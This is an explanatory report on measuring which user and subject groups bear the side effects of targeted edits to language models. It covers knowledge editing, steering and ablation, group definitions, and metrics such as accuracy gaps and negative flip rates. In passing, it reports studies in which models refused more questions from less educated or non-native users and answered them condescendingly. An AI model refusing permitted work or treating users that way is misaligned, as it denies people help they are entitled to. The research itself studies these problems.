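# Measuring whom a targeted edit to a deployed AI model harms

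## What is a targeted edit, and why ask whom it harms?

A targeted edit is a change that a developer makes to a trained AI model to alter only one fact, behaviour or component. The developer might correct an outdated answer, make a chatbot less likely to refuse harmless requests, or switch off a part of the model that produces swearing. In practice, the edit usually changes other things too, and any change the developer did not intend is a side effect. One model may serve people who ask about very different things in very different languages, so the edit's side effects may affect some of them more than others.

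### Weights, layers and activations

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that researchers often use for this work, has 32 layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector. After the final layer, the model computes its prediction from the last token's vector.

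A developer can edit a model's weights or its activations. The weights are the numbers inside the layers. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every user and every question. The activations are the vectors that the layers compute anew for each input.

### Three kinds of edit

A knowledge edit makes a model give a new answer about one fact, usually by changing weights. GPT-style models complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, showed how to make the answer "Paris" by changing a single weight matrix in a middle layer. Their method, ROME, treats the matrix $W$ as a lookup table. A key vector that stands for a subject goes in, and a value vector that carries stored facts about the subject comes out. ROME first computes a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle, by averaging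 activations over short texts that end in its name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that leads the model to output "Paris". Finally it replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Here $C$ is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records which keys are common so that the edit can disturb them as little as possible. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, as intended. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a "rank-one" change, the simplest kind of low-rank change. But the edit also shifts the output for any other key $k$, by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^T k$. The output stays nearly the same only for subjects whose keys make that number close to zero, so the side effects will be uneven.

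Some knowledge edits don't change a model's original weights. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, sort the methods into four families. Two rewrite existing weights, one adds new parameters beside them, and one stores the new facts outside the model and looks them up when needed.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. In the usual form, the developer picks a layer and adds a scaled vector there:

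$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtained $w$ by running the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. A vector for weddings made GPT-2 XL bring up the topic in more than 90% of its outputs, against about 2% without it. Later methods average the difference over many pairs of prompts. The vector may be the same for everybody, but its effect is not: as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the effect depends on the activation to which it is added and on what the later layers do with the sum.

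Ablation takes something out. The simplest version sets the output of a component to zero. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, did this to 5 of the 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) in Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell by 40.6 percentage points. They were trying to find out where the skill sits, and had no wish to improve a product, but the operation is the same. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists two alternatives to zeroing: replacing an activation with its average value, and projecting it so that one direction disappears. For a direction $u$ of length one, the projection is

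$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Directions matter because many concepts, including a person's race or gender, seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a gentler variant of projection in models that screened job applicants. They found the directions for race and gender and moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups, because plain removal had left some models unable to give a valid answer. It makes more sense to group projection with ablation because it removes a component, though some researchers class it as steering because it too acts on activations.

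### Why developers edit

The obvious alternative to a targeted edit is to retrain the model or to continue its training on new data (fine-tuning). Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *UltraEdit* that full retraining is too slow and expensive for frequent updates. Their method can edit a model with 7 billion weights on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The method in *LOKI* (2026) took 17.6 seconds per edit on a model of about that size. Steering can take even less computation, as Turner and colleagues needed two prompts and no optimisation.

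The other alternative is to change the prompt, which takes almost no effort. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses a landscape to compare the options. Fine-tuning reshapes the ground, a prompt changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path. Steering is also easy to switch off, whereas fine-tuning is hard to undo. Small changes in wording or surrounding text can undo a prompt's effect. Karvonen and Marks found, for example, that instructions not to discriminate worked in simple hiring tests, but once the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by race or gender by as much as 12%. Neutralising the two directions inside the open models reduced the gap to under 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all.

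The case for targeted edits is strong on cost and speed but weaker on precision. Ren and colleagues found that the weight-editing methods they tested consistently damaged core abilities, and that retrieving the new fact from a text store worked better in every condition. Older methods do especially badly over long runs of edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave only 1.4% of the intended new answers after a long series of edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME. Some newer methods avoid this collapse: the paper's own method reached 83%, and Gu and colleagues report up to 2 million edits at high accuracy. Steering has a similar problem with precision. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports significant shifts in 33–50% of the pairs of behaviours it tested.

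### How researchers test an edit

Researchers usually test a knowledge edit for three things. Success (also called efficacy or reliability) is whether the model gives the new answer to the question the developer edited. Generalisation is whether it also gives the new answer to paraphrases of that question. Specificity, or locality, is whether everything outside the target stays the same. Many studies now add portability, which is whether the model also gets right what should follow from the edit, such as the answer to the reversed question.

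The three can differ widely. Meng and colleagues built a test set called CounterFact, in which each edit inserts a false fact. Its specificity questions are about neighbours, which are other subjects for which the old answer is true and should remain so. For an edit to the Space Needle, a neighbour would be another landmark in Seattle. They also used zsRE, an older question set whose specificity questions are about randomly chosen unrelated facts. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL, in percent.

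| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Neighbours (CounterFact) | Random unrelated facts (zsRE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 23.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 24.2 |

The first three columns show how often the model rated the right one of two answers as more probable (for success and paraphrases, "right" means the new, false answer). The last column shows ordinary accuracy, so its level is not comparable with the others, and the change within each column is what matters. Plain fine-tuning did extremely well on success. It lowered specificity by one point on the zsRE measure but by almost 38 points on the neighbour measure. On the larger GPT-J, the same procedure left nearly 90% of neighbour questions wrong. Both measures are called "specificity",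 and a developer who ran only the zsRE test would have seen almost none of this damage.

Steering has been tested less thoroughly. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviewed twelve steering methods and benchmarks. Eight checked fluency or general performance in some way. Two tested behaviours closely related to the target, one of them only in part, and none tested whether those behaviours held under adversarial prompts.

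### What a single average leaves out

Whatever questions it uses, a specificity score is normally one average. In the version that Ren and colleagues set out, it is the share of unrelated questions on which the model's answer is the same before and after the edit:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{after}}(x_i) = f_{\text{before}}(x_i)\}$$

The $1/n$ gives every test question the same weight, so a changed answer about a minor film counts as much as a changed answer about somebody's citizenship. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) object in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* that such scores "penalize all unintended edits equally", though some do more harm than others.

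Because each question counts equally, a group's influence on the score is its share of the test set. A serious loss for a group that supplies few questions therefore barely changes the score, and a loss for speakers of a language that the test set omits does not change it at all. When the score is plain accuracy, as on zsRE, gains for one group can also cancel losses for another.

A result from Bair and colleagues shows how an average score can miss a large loss, although it concerns kinds of test rather than groups of people. In two smaller Llama models, zeroing a single attention head cut scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to about the level of guessing. The average of three other general tests hardly changed, so anyone who saw only that average would have thought the edit harmless.

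The individual questions are often poor as well. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 specificity questions sampled from zsRE before any edit. Its answers agreed with the official ones only about 33% of the time. For the other two thirds, the test checks whether an edit preserved knowledge that the model had not shown before it. They propose dropping the official answers and measuring how much the model's output probabilities change after the edit. This would probably give a better average, but someone would still have to split it by group to see whom the edit harms.

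### Who bears the unintended changes?

An edit can harm the people a model writes about, as when it starts to get the nationality of scientists from one region wrong, or the people who use it, as when its answers get worse in one language. Either could happen while the model's average performance barely changes. The operations above give some reason to expect this, because a rank-one change moves each subject by a different amount and a steering vector has different effects in different contexts. But these facts don't show that the damage follows lines such as race, gender or language, so that has to be measured.

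Few studies have measured whom a targeted edit harms. Halevy and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had yet to report the standard editing scores by demographic group, and they built a dataset, Seesaw-CF, to start doing this. Some newer work comes close to measuring this harm. *PersonaEdit* (2026) divides users into three sets by how accurately the model predicted their responses before editing, but it compares how much those users benefited from edits made for them. Karvonen and Marks measured hiring gaps by race and gender because their edit was meant to close them. For general ability, they relied on overall MMLU scores, which fell by less than 0.5% for some models and by 1–3.7% for others. These scores don't show whether the loss fell mainly on questions about one group or on one kind of user.

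Because there is so little direct evidence, this report also relies on studies of related interventions, such as shrinking models and reducing bias. How informative each study is depends on how similar its changes to the model are to a targeted edit. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models with between 1 and 30 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and from groups that appear as names or descriptions in a prompt. Applying it to a deployed product and its actual users requires a fairly large extrapolation.

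## Which groups should be compared?

To find out whom an edit harms, a developer must first decide which groups' results to measure separately. The broadest division is between subject groups, the people a model's text is about, and user groups, the people who use the model. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of OpenAI's chatbots, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) make much the same division, calling fairness to the user "first-person" and fairness to the people a system ranks or screens "third-person". A single chat can involve both a user and a subject. In one of their examples, a user named Lakisha is writing a reference letter with a chatbot, and the subject of the letter is Emily.

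An edit can harm the people a model describes without harming the people who use it, or the reverse. Suppose a developer corrects the birthplace of one Nigerian novelist, and the model then starts to give the wrong nationality for other Nigerian writers. The error misrepresents those writers no matter who asks about them, but it doesn't affect a Nigerian user who wants help with a spreadsheet. Or suppose the developer steers a model to refuse fewer requests, and its Swahili becomes harder to follow. Swahili speakers then get worse help with everything, while the model still correctly answers English questions about Kenyans and Tanzanians.

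For the same reason, a benchmark about a group's members doesn't measure how well a model serves them. Members may ask about different things, in different words or another language. For example, the hiring tests that Karvonen and Marks used measure how a model assesses Black applicants, not whether it gives Black users good help with their résumés. Eloundou and colleagues suggest that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

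Some benchmarks change the subject and the language of their questions together. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the BLEnD benchmark, on which models did well on questions about US culture and much worse on questions about Ethiopian culture asked in Amharic. The drop could come from gaps in what the models know about Ethiopia, from weak Amharic, or from both. Asking about both cultures in both languages would separate the two causes. Doing this before and after an edit would show whether the edit harmed the model's knowledge of a culture, its ability in a language, or both.

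### Does the quality of an answer depend on who asks?

There is fair evidence that how well a model answers can depend on who is asking, even when nobody has edited the model. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, with a short biography of the user before each one. Of these questions, 817 came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and the rest were science exam questions. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education, and for non-native English speakers, than they were with no biography. Accuracy fell most for users who were both. Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

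These models are now old, and people rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. The researchers also acknowledge that their biographies may be caricatures, which could exaggerate the effect. A newer paper, *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026), found a smaller effect. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA varied by up to 3.8% with the user's stated identity. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish true from false answers using the model's activations. The results suggested that the model had much the same knowledge available for every user, but that the stated identity affected which answer it gave. If so, a test of stored facts that omits the user's identity would miss this kind of gap.

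Eloundou and colleagues, by contrast, found no statistically significant difference in response quality by the gender or race that a user's name implied. They took the first messages of real chats, including 1.1 million from paying ChatGPT users, and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. They then used a language model to grade the responses on accuracy, clarity and other qualities.

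Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers told the model who was asking. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of doing so across seven models, using 24 combinations of a task with a trait (age, gender or race). Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations when the user's own message stated the trait. They differed in 9 with real chat histories from members of each group, which Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues consider the most realistic signal, and in 1 with a name in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a chat). So the large effects from biographies and the null result from names may both be correct, but a developer can't learn from either how big the gap is for actual users.

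### Ways to define user groups

The simplest way to group users is by the language or dialect of their prompts, which a developer can usually detect without knowing anything else about them. But many bilingual people write to chatbots in English, and a test that treats English as one group averages their results with those of native speakers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, estimated how much response quality might vary with fluency within such a group. They had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at set levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of the results to 34 open models. Each one-point rise on one of their four-point fluency scales went with a rise of 0.04–0.14 points in response quality, on a five-point scale. For comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

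That is a substantial effect, though no actual learners wrote the prompts, and the grading model's scores correlated only moderately with human graders' scores (0.55). One of the fluency scales also covers how well the writer develops an idea, so some of the less fluent prompts may have given the models less information.

Stated attributes, such as race, age or education, are easy to test because a researcher can change one phrase and keep the rest of the prompt. But how a prompt signals a group can matter more than which group it signals. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) measured how names, dialect, chat histories and explicit labels each shifted the advice of three models, including GPT-5.2. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the same kind of signal was used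 for both, while the shifts for a single group correlated at only about 0.66 across different kinds of signal. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found partly opposite effects in two small open models, depending on whether a user named an identity or wrote in a dialect associated with it.

In a live product, most users never state these attributes, so the developer must ask or guess. Wrong guesses can hide a whole group. Weeber and colleagues found strong differences for non-binary users in six of eight tasks, mainly when the prompt stated their gender. They found none when the prompt gave only a name, perhaps because no name reliably signals that a person is non-binary. Names are also often missing. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

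Guessing also raises a privacy problem. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the standard discussion of how to design tests by group, warns that inferring people's race or gender imposes a label on them. It adds that a dataset containing such labels can do harm, and that some people may not want the evaluation at all, whatever its benefits. Asking volunteers is more accurate and allows consent, but it costs more and puts the burden on groups that are often already disadvantaged.

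Grouping by task avoids most of this, because the task is visible in the request. It can also show a problem that an overall rate hides. Across random English prompts, Eloundou and colleagues detected harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs. When users asked the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a story, the rate was above 2%. However, their 66 common tasks covered only about a third of prompts. A task also doesn't identify a group of people, since tenants and landlords both ask about leases. Occupation would come closer, but the developer would again have to ask for it or guess.

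Region matters because people ask about local laws, places and institutions. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* reports that users in poorer regions who ask about local matters often get Western-slanted or invented answers. A developer can often estimate a user's country from their internet connection, but a country contains many languages and levels of education, and these traits may matter more. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found essentially no significant differences by country in GPT-4 or Llama 3 among highly educated users, but country had a larger effect among less educated users.

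The last approach is to start with the cases that got worse after an edit and search for properties they share. A developer can do this with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits cases by whichever property best separates good results from bad. The search can find slices that nobody thought to list, but some may be due to chance, and others, such as "long prompts that contain a table", may not correspond to any group of people. A later section explains how to automate the search.

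All these definitions can miss harm at an intersection, meaning harm to people who belong to two or more groups at once. Suppose a test has 400 cases, 100 for each combination of high or low education with native or non-native English. If an edit breaks 20 answers for less educated non-native speakers and none for anyone else, accuracy for that combination falls by 20 percentage points. It falls by 10 for less educated users as a whole, by 10 for non-native speakers as a whole, and by 5 overall. *Gender Shades*, a study cited by Barocas and colleagues, found that three commercial systems for classifying gender from images made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or on people with darker skin overall. Testing intersections can take a lot of computation, however. For this reason, Weeber and colleagues used ten single categories of age, gender and race but left out their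 36 combinations.

### When the same behaviour costs users different amounts

Even when a model behaves the same way towards all users, that behaviour may harm some of them more than others. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated how often a refusal makes people abandon a chat, using logs of real conversations with 15 deployed models. Chatbot replies are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case, adjusting for remaining differences in the prompts' content and their scores from an automatic risk filter. The study covered 19 pairings of a model with a pool of conversations, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In 7 of those 13, a refusal significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by 3 to 17 percentage points.

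One snapshot of GPT-4o appeared in two pools from the same chat service. A refusal lowered re-engagement by 7.6 points in general traffic (95% interval 2.7–12.6) and by 2.9 points in a "risky-enriched" pool (1.5–4.4). That pool's name is misleading, because both estimates use only prompts above the same low risk score, and the median score among those prompts was lower in the enriched pool (0.14) than in general traffic (0.18). So the smaller drop in the enriched pool doesn't show that people with riskier requests mind refusals less.

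Kireyev concludes that the cost of a refusal depends on the users as well as the model. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. If the pools are independent, the difference of 4.7 points has a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 9.9, which includes zero. The estimates for GPT-4o-mini differ in the opposite direction, with a loss of 1.0 points on general traffic and 4.9 in the enriched pool, though neither is distinguishable from zero. Continuing after a refusal is also a poor measure of satisfaction. Across the 13 combinations, 58% of the messages that users typed after a refusal retried the request, and another 20% tried to get round the model's safeguards.

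RAW measures the harm from refusals by models that nobody edited during the study. Its results still help in choosing groups to compare, because many edits change how often a model refuses. If an edit caused one extra refusal per 100 conversations in each GPT-4o pool, Kireyev's central estimates would imply about 7.6 extra abandoned chats per 10,000 in general traffic and 2.9 in the enriched pool. Counting only refusals would make the harm look equal. The calculation assumes that the new refusals would resemble the old ones, which an edit might well change.

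### Does the choice of groups decide the result?

The choice of groups can largely determine whether an edit appears harmful. The comparison by Weeber and colleagues shows that the signal used to indicate group membership can by itself determine whether a gap appears. Tonneau and colleagues found that even the direction of the gap between Black and White users in GPT-5.2's legal advice depended on the signal. Someone could also make an edit look safe by merging groups until a loss disappears, or make it look harmful by splitting them until a loss appears by chance. A developer who tests 40 unaffected groups at the usual 5% level should expect about two false alarms.

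The usual reply is to choose the groups before anyone sees the results, then also search for groups that were missed. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test hypotheses stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for problems worth testing properly. They consider most well-known evaluations by group exploratory. They also warn that a search can overfit, picking up patterns that exist only in the cases searched. The developer can guard against this by searching one set of test cases and checking any apparent problem on a separate set.

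A confirmatory test must also rule out other explanations, which is hard. Barocas and colleagues mention a US government evaluation in which face recognition systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person if that person was Asian, possibly because more time had passed between the photographs. Tests of edits have an advantage because the developer can run the same prompts before and after the change, so a group whose questions were always harder doesn't look newly harmed. But if one group writes longer prompts and the edit worsens responses to long prompts, the edit does harm that group, and to fix the problem the developer needs to know that length is the cause.

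The comparison should also account for random variation. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, 2025) compared models' factual answers across 100 invented users, and also asked each question 100 times for a single user to measure how much the answers varied by chance. The equivalent for an edit is to run the unedited model twice and compare the results.

The reply deals with groups chosen after the fact, but a developer can still choose convenient groups in advance. A search also can't detect harm to people who are absent from the test data, such as Amharic speakers when nobody collected prompts in Amharic. Publishing the list of groups, with reasons, at least lets outsiders see who is missing. It also limits what a developer can claim from a good result to saying that the edit did no detectable harm to the listed groups, which is much weaker than saying that it harmed nobody.

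The groups to compare first should depend on the edit. If the edit corrects a fact about a person, it makes sense to start with subject groups that share that person's nationality or profession. If it changes refusals, user groups defined by language and task are probably more urgent, and any group defined by a personal attribute needs at least two different signals of membership.

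## How is uneven harm calculated?

Once a developer has chosen the groups, the simplest way to look for harm is to compare each group's accuracy before and after the edit. *Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for this. The paper is about pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller, but the formulas use only the results of two versions of a model on the same test cases, so they work for any edit.

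### Accuracy gaps

Let $A_{\text{before}}(g)$ be the share of group $g$'s test cases that the original model gets right, and $A_{\text{after}}(g)$ the share that the edited model gets right. The group accuracy gap is

$$\Delta_g = A_{\text{before}}(g) - A_{\text{after}}(g)$$

A positive gap is a loss and a negative gap is a gain. The same subtraction for all test cases together gives the overall gap, $\Delta$. The excess accuracy gap is how much more a group lost than the test set as a whole:

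$$\psi_g = \Delta_g - \Delta$$

The largest difference between any two groups is the biggest group gap minus the smallest:

$$\Psi = \max_g \Delta_g - \min_g \Delta_g$$

Suppose 90% of the cases in a test set come from group A and the other 10% from group B. After an edit, the results are as follows.

| | Share of cases | Correct before | Correct after | Accuracy gap (points) | Excess gap (points) |
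|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 80% | 80.5% | −0.5 | −0.85 |
| Group B | 10% | 70% | 62% | 8 | 7.65 |
| All cases | 100% | 79% | 78.65% | 0.35 | 0 |

The overall score fell by only about a third of a point, but group B lost 8 points while group A gained 0.5, so the difference between their losses is 8 − (−0.5) = 8.5 points.

The 8 matters most to a user in group B, who should expect about 8 fewer right answers per 100 if their questions resemble the test cases. The other two numbers are more useful to the developer. The excess gap of 7.65 shows that B's loss is more than its share of a general decline. The 8.5 is a useful warning sign when there are dozens of groups, but it doesn't show which groups are involved or whether any of them got worse. Two groups that gained 1 point and 9.5 points would produce the same figure.

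The excess gap also depends on the mix of the test set, because the overall score includes the group itself. With two groups, where B's share of the cases is $p_B$,

$$\psi_B = (1 - p_B)(\Delta_B - \Delta_A)$$

When group B makes up 10% of cases, the excess gap is 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65. If B made up half the cases, the same 8-point loss would give an excess gap of 4.25. A developer can avoid this dependence on group size by comparing each group with everyone outside it.

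### Answers that go from right to wrong

An accuracy gap is a net figure, so it can hide a lot of change. Suppose B has 1,000 test cases, of which the original model got 700 right. The edit turns 110 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, which leaves 620. The net loss is 80 answers, or 8 points. The negative flip rate counts only the answers that got worse:

$$\text{NFR}_g = \frac{\text{cases in } g \text{ that were right before and are wrong after}}{\text{all cases in } g}$$

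For B it is 110/1,000, or 11%. Subtracting the 3% of cases that improved gives the 8-point gap again.

The 11% is closer to what an existing user would notice. Of the 700 questions the model used to answer correctly, it now gets nearly 16% wrong, so someone in group B who relied on those answers would find about one in six of them wrong. The 30 corrections are real benefits, but they may help different people or involve questions that users had already learned not to ask.

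The measure comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) considered photo software whose new version makes mistakes that the old one didn't. They compared two copies of one network, trained from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy was the correct one on half of those images, switching from one to the other would introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the test images without improving overall accuracy.

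*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in language tasks. Replacing BERT, an early language model, with a larger version raised accuracy at recognising duplicate questions by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of the answers went from right to wrong.

Some researchers count changes in both directions as "flips", which would make B's rate 14%. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counted them this way in models compressed by quantisation, which stores their numbers less precisely. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The two directions nearly cancelled because the models' wrong answers had narrower margins than their right ones. In one compressed version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers on the MMLU exam changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

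Margins may also help explain why an edit would hurt one group more. If the original model only narrowly favoured the right answer to many of B's questions, a disturbance that leaves A's answers unchanged could make B's wrong. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives some support for this. Among prediction models of similar accuracy, it found that differences between groups in the predicted probabilities led to unequal flip rates. How a developer chooses a model can also matter. In one case, optimising for a fairness measure flipped the predictions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men.

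Groups with high accuracy have more right answers to lose, which complicates comparisons between groups. Yan and colleagues therefore divide the negative flip rate by the rate that would occur if the two models' errors were unrelated, which is the old accuracy times the new error rate. For B, that is 0.11 / (0.70 × 0.38), or about 41%. That would be surprisingly high for a targeted edit, which should leave most answers unchanged. Some flips are caused by restarting the software or processing cases in different batches, not by the edit, and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work that counts only the flips in excess of these.

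### Absolute and relative losses

B's error rate rose from 30% to 38%, an absolute rise of 8 percentage points and a relative rise of about 27%. Both measures are correct, but they can rank groups differently. If a third group, C, falls from 95% to 91% accuracy, its error rate rises from 5% to 9%, which is a smaller absolute rise than B's (4 percentage points) but a larger relative one (80%).

| | Correct before and after | Loss in points | Relative fall in accuracy | Relative rise in errors |
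|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 70% → 62% | 8 | 11.4% | 26.7% |
| Group C | 95% → 91% | 4 | 4.2% | 80% |

B loses more accuracy in percentage points, but C has the larger relative increase in errors. B also has the larger relative loss of accuracy, so a developer who reports a "relative" loss needs to say whether it is relative to the original accuracy or the original error rate.

Health researchers have the same problem with survival and death rates. *Race and Mortality Revisited* notes that studies of racial differences in cancer outcomes often treat survival and mortality as interchangeable, although as survival improves, relative differences in survival tend to shrink and relative differences in mortality tend to grow. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) shows that absolute and relative gaps can also move in opposite directions when both groups' rates rise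 or fall together. For example, suppose an edit cut group A's error rate from 20% to 10% and group B's from 30% to 18%. The difference would narrow from 10 points to 8, but B's error rate would rise from 1.5 times A's to 1.8 times.

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues that ratios are better because absolute differences ignore how common errors were before the edit, and so understate disparities where errors are rare. This is a good argument when the errors are serious. If wrong drug doses rose from 0.1% of answers to 0.3%, describing the change as a loss of 0.2 points would hide the fact that they had tripled. But ratios are unstable when there were only a few errors before the edit, and they don't show how many people the edit affects. B loses 800 right answers per 10,000 questions because of the edit, and C loses 400.

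For most edits, it makes sense to start with the change in accuracy in percentage points, and to add the relative rise in errors where mistakes are rare and serious. Giving each group's accuracy before and after the edit lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer and helps prevent misreadings. For example, *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) reports changes as a percentage of the original score. When one model's average on maths questions in five languages fell from 49.8 to 43.3, the paper reported a drop of 13.1%, although the loss was 6.5 points.

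### Old inequality and new harm

In the worked example, group A's accuracy was 10 points higher than group B's before the edit and 18.5 points higher afterwards. The edit caused the extra 8.5 points but not the original 10. This is why Hashemizadeh and colleagues compare each group's accuracy after the edit with its own accuracy before it. Previous work on pruning had tried to equalise the pruned model's performance across groups, regardless of how well the original model performed on each group.

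An edit can pass this kind of test even though the model remains much worse for B. The edit isn't to blame for that older problem, but a developer who publishes only the changes makes the problem easy to overlook.

In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) compare an updated model with a frozen copy of the original on the same cases. They warn that the difference between groups can shrink because one group's results got worse, so they also look at the change within each group. For example, if group A fell from 80% to 72% and group B stayed at 70%, the difference would drop from 10 points to 2 without helping anyone.

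Measuring only the size of the difference between groups can miss even more. Suppose A fell from 80% to 70% and B rose from 70% to 80%. The difference would still be 10 points. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) keeps the plus and minus signs for this reason. The largest difference between the groups' signed changes, $\Psi$, also reflects the swap. It would be 20 points, because A lost 10 and B gained 10.

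Excess gaps can miss harm that falls equally on both groups. If A and B each lost 8 points, both excess gaps would be zero, and so would the difference between the groups. If A gained 5 points and B gained 1, B would have an excess gap of 3.6 points despite having improved. A developer who checked only excess gaps would miss the harm from the first edit and worry about the second, even though it helped both groups. The group accuracy gap therefore has to appear alongside the excess gaps. A later section discusses what limits to set on each.

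### What accuracy misses in open-ended answers

So far every answer has been either right or wrong. Many of the things people want from a chatbot, such as a summary or a letter, can get worse without becoming wrong. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, extended negative flips to such tasks by giving each output a score $S$ for its similarity to a reference answer $y_i$ and taking the difference:

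$$D(x_i) = S(\text{after}(x_i), y_i) - S(\text{before}(x_i), y_i)$$

The negative flip rate is the share of cases where $D$ is below zero, and the average size of those drops shows how serious they are. Echterhoff and colleagues tried this on models that summarise chats. They scored each summary by the words it shared with a reference summary. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised the average score from 32.06 to 32.28, but 49% of the summaries scored lower than before. Many of those drops were probably trivial, so the rate means little without the average size.

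They also count cases where one wrong answer replaces another, since users may have learned to work around the old mistake. A developer can calculate these measures separately for each group, but they detect only changes that affect the score $S$. A score based on word overlap, for instance, is a poor measure of whether a reply is rude.

The developer should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did this in their tests with user biographies, recording each response as correct, incorrect or refused. Suppose that 70 of the 110 answers that B lost were refusals, and that the model refused nothing else. If refusals count as errors, B's accuracy is still 62%. If the developer leaves them out, it is 620 out of 930, or 66.7%, and the measured loss falls from 8 points to 3.3. The distinction also matters to users, because a refusal sends them elsewhere while a false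 answer may mislead them.

Accuracy also doesn't measure tone. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. An edit could make this problem better or worse without changing which answers are marked correct.

In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured such changes by having a language model rate text from before and after steering on qualities such as formality and use of evidence, using a scale of 0 to 2. They kept the 15 qualities on which the model's ratings agreed reasonably well with a person's. Steering produced a significant shift in 86% of their tests. Perplexity, a common check on fluency based on how predictable a text is, was at best moderately correlated with the ratings. They didn't compare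 groups of users, but the same ratings could be used to do so.

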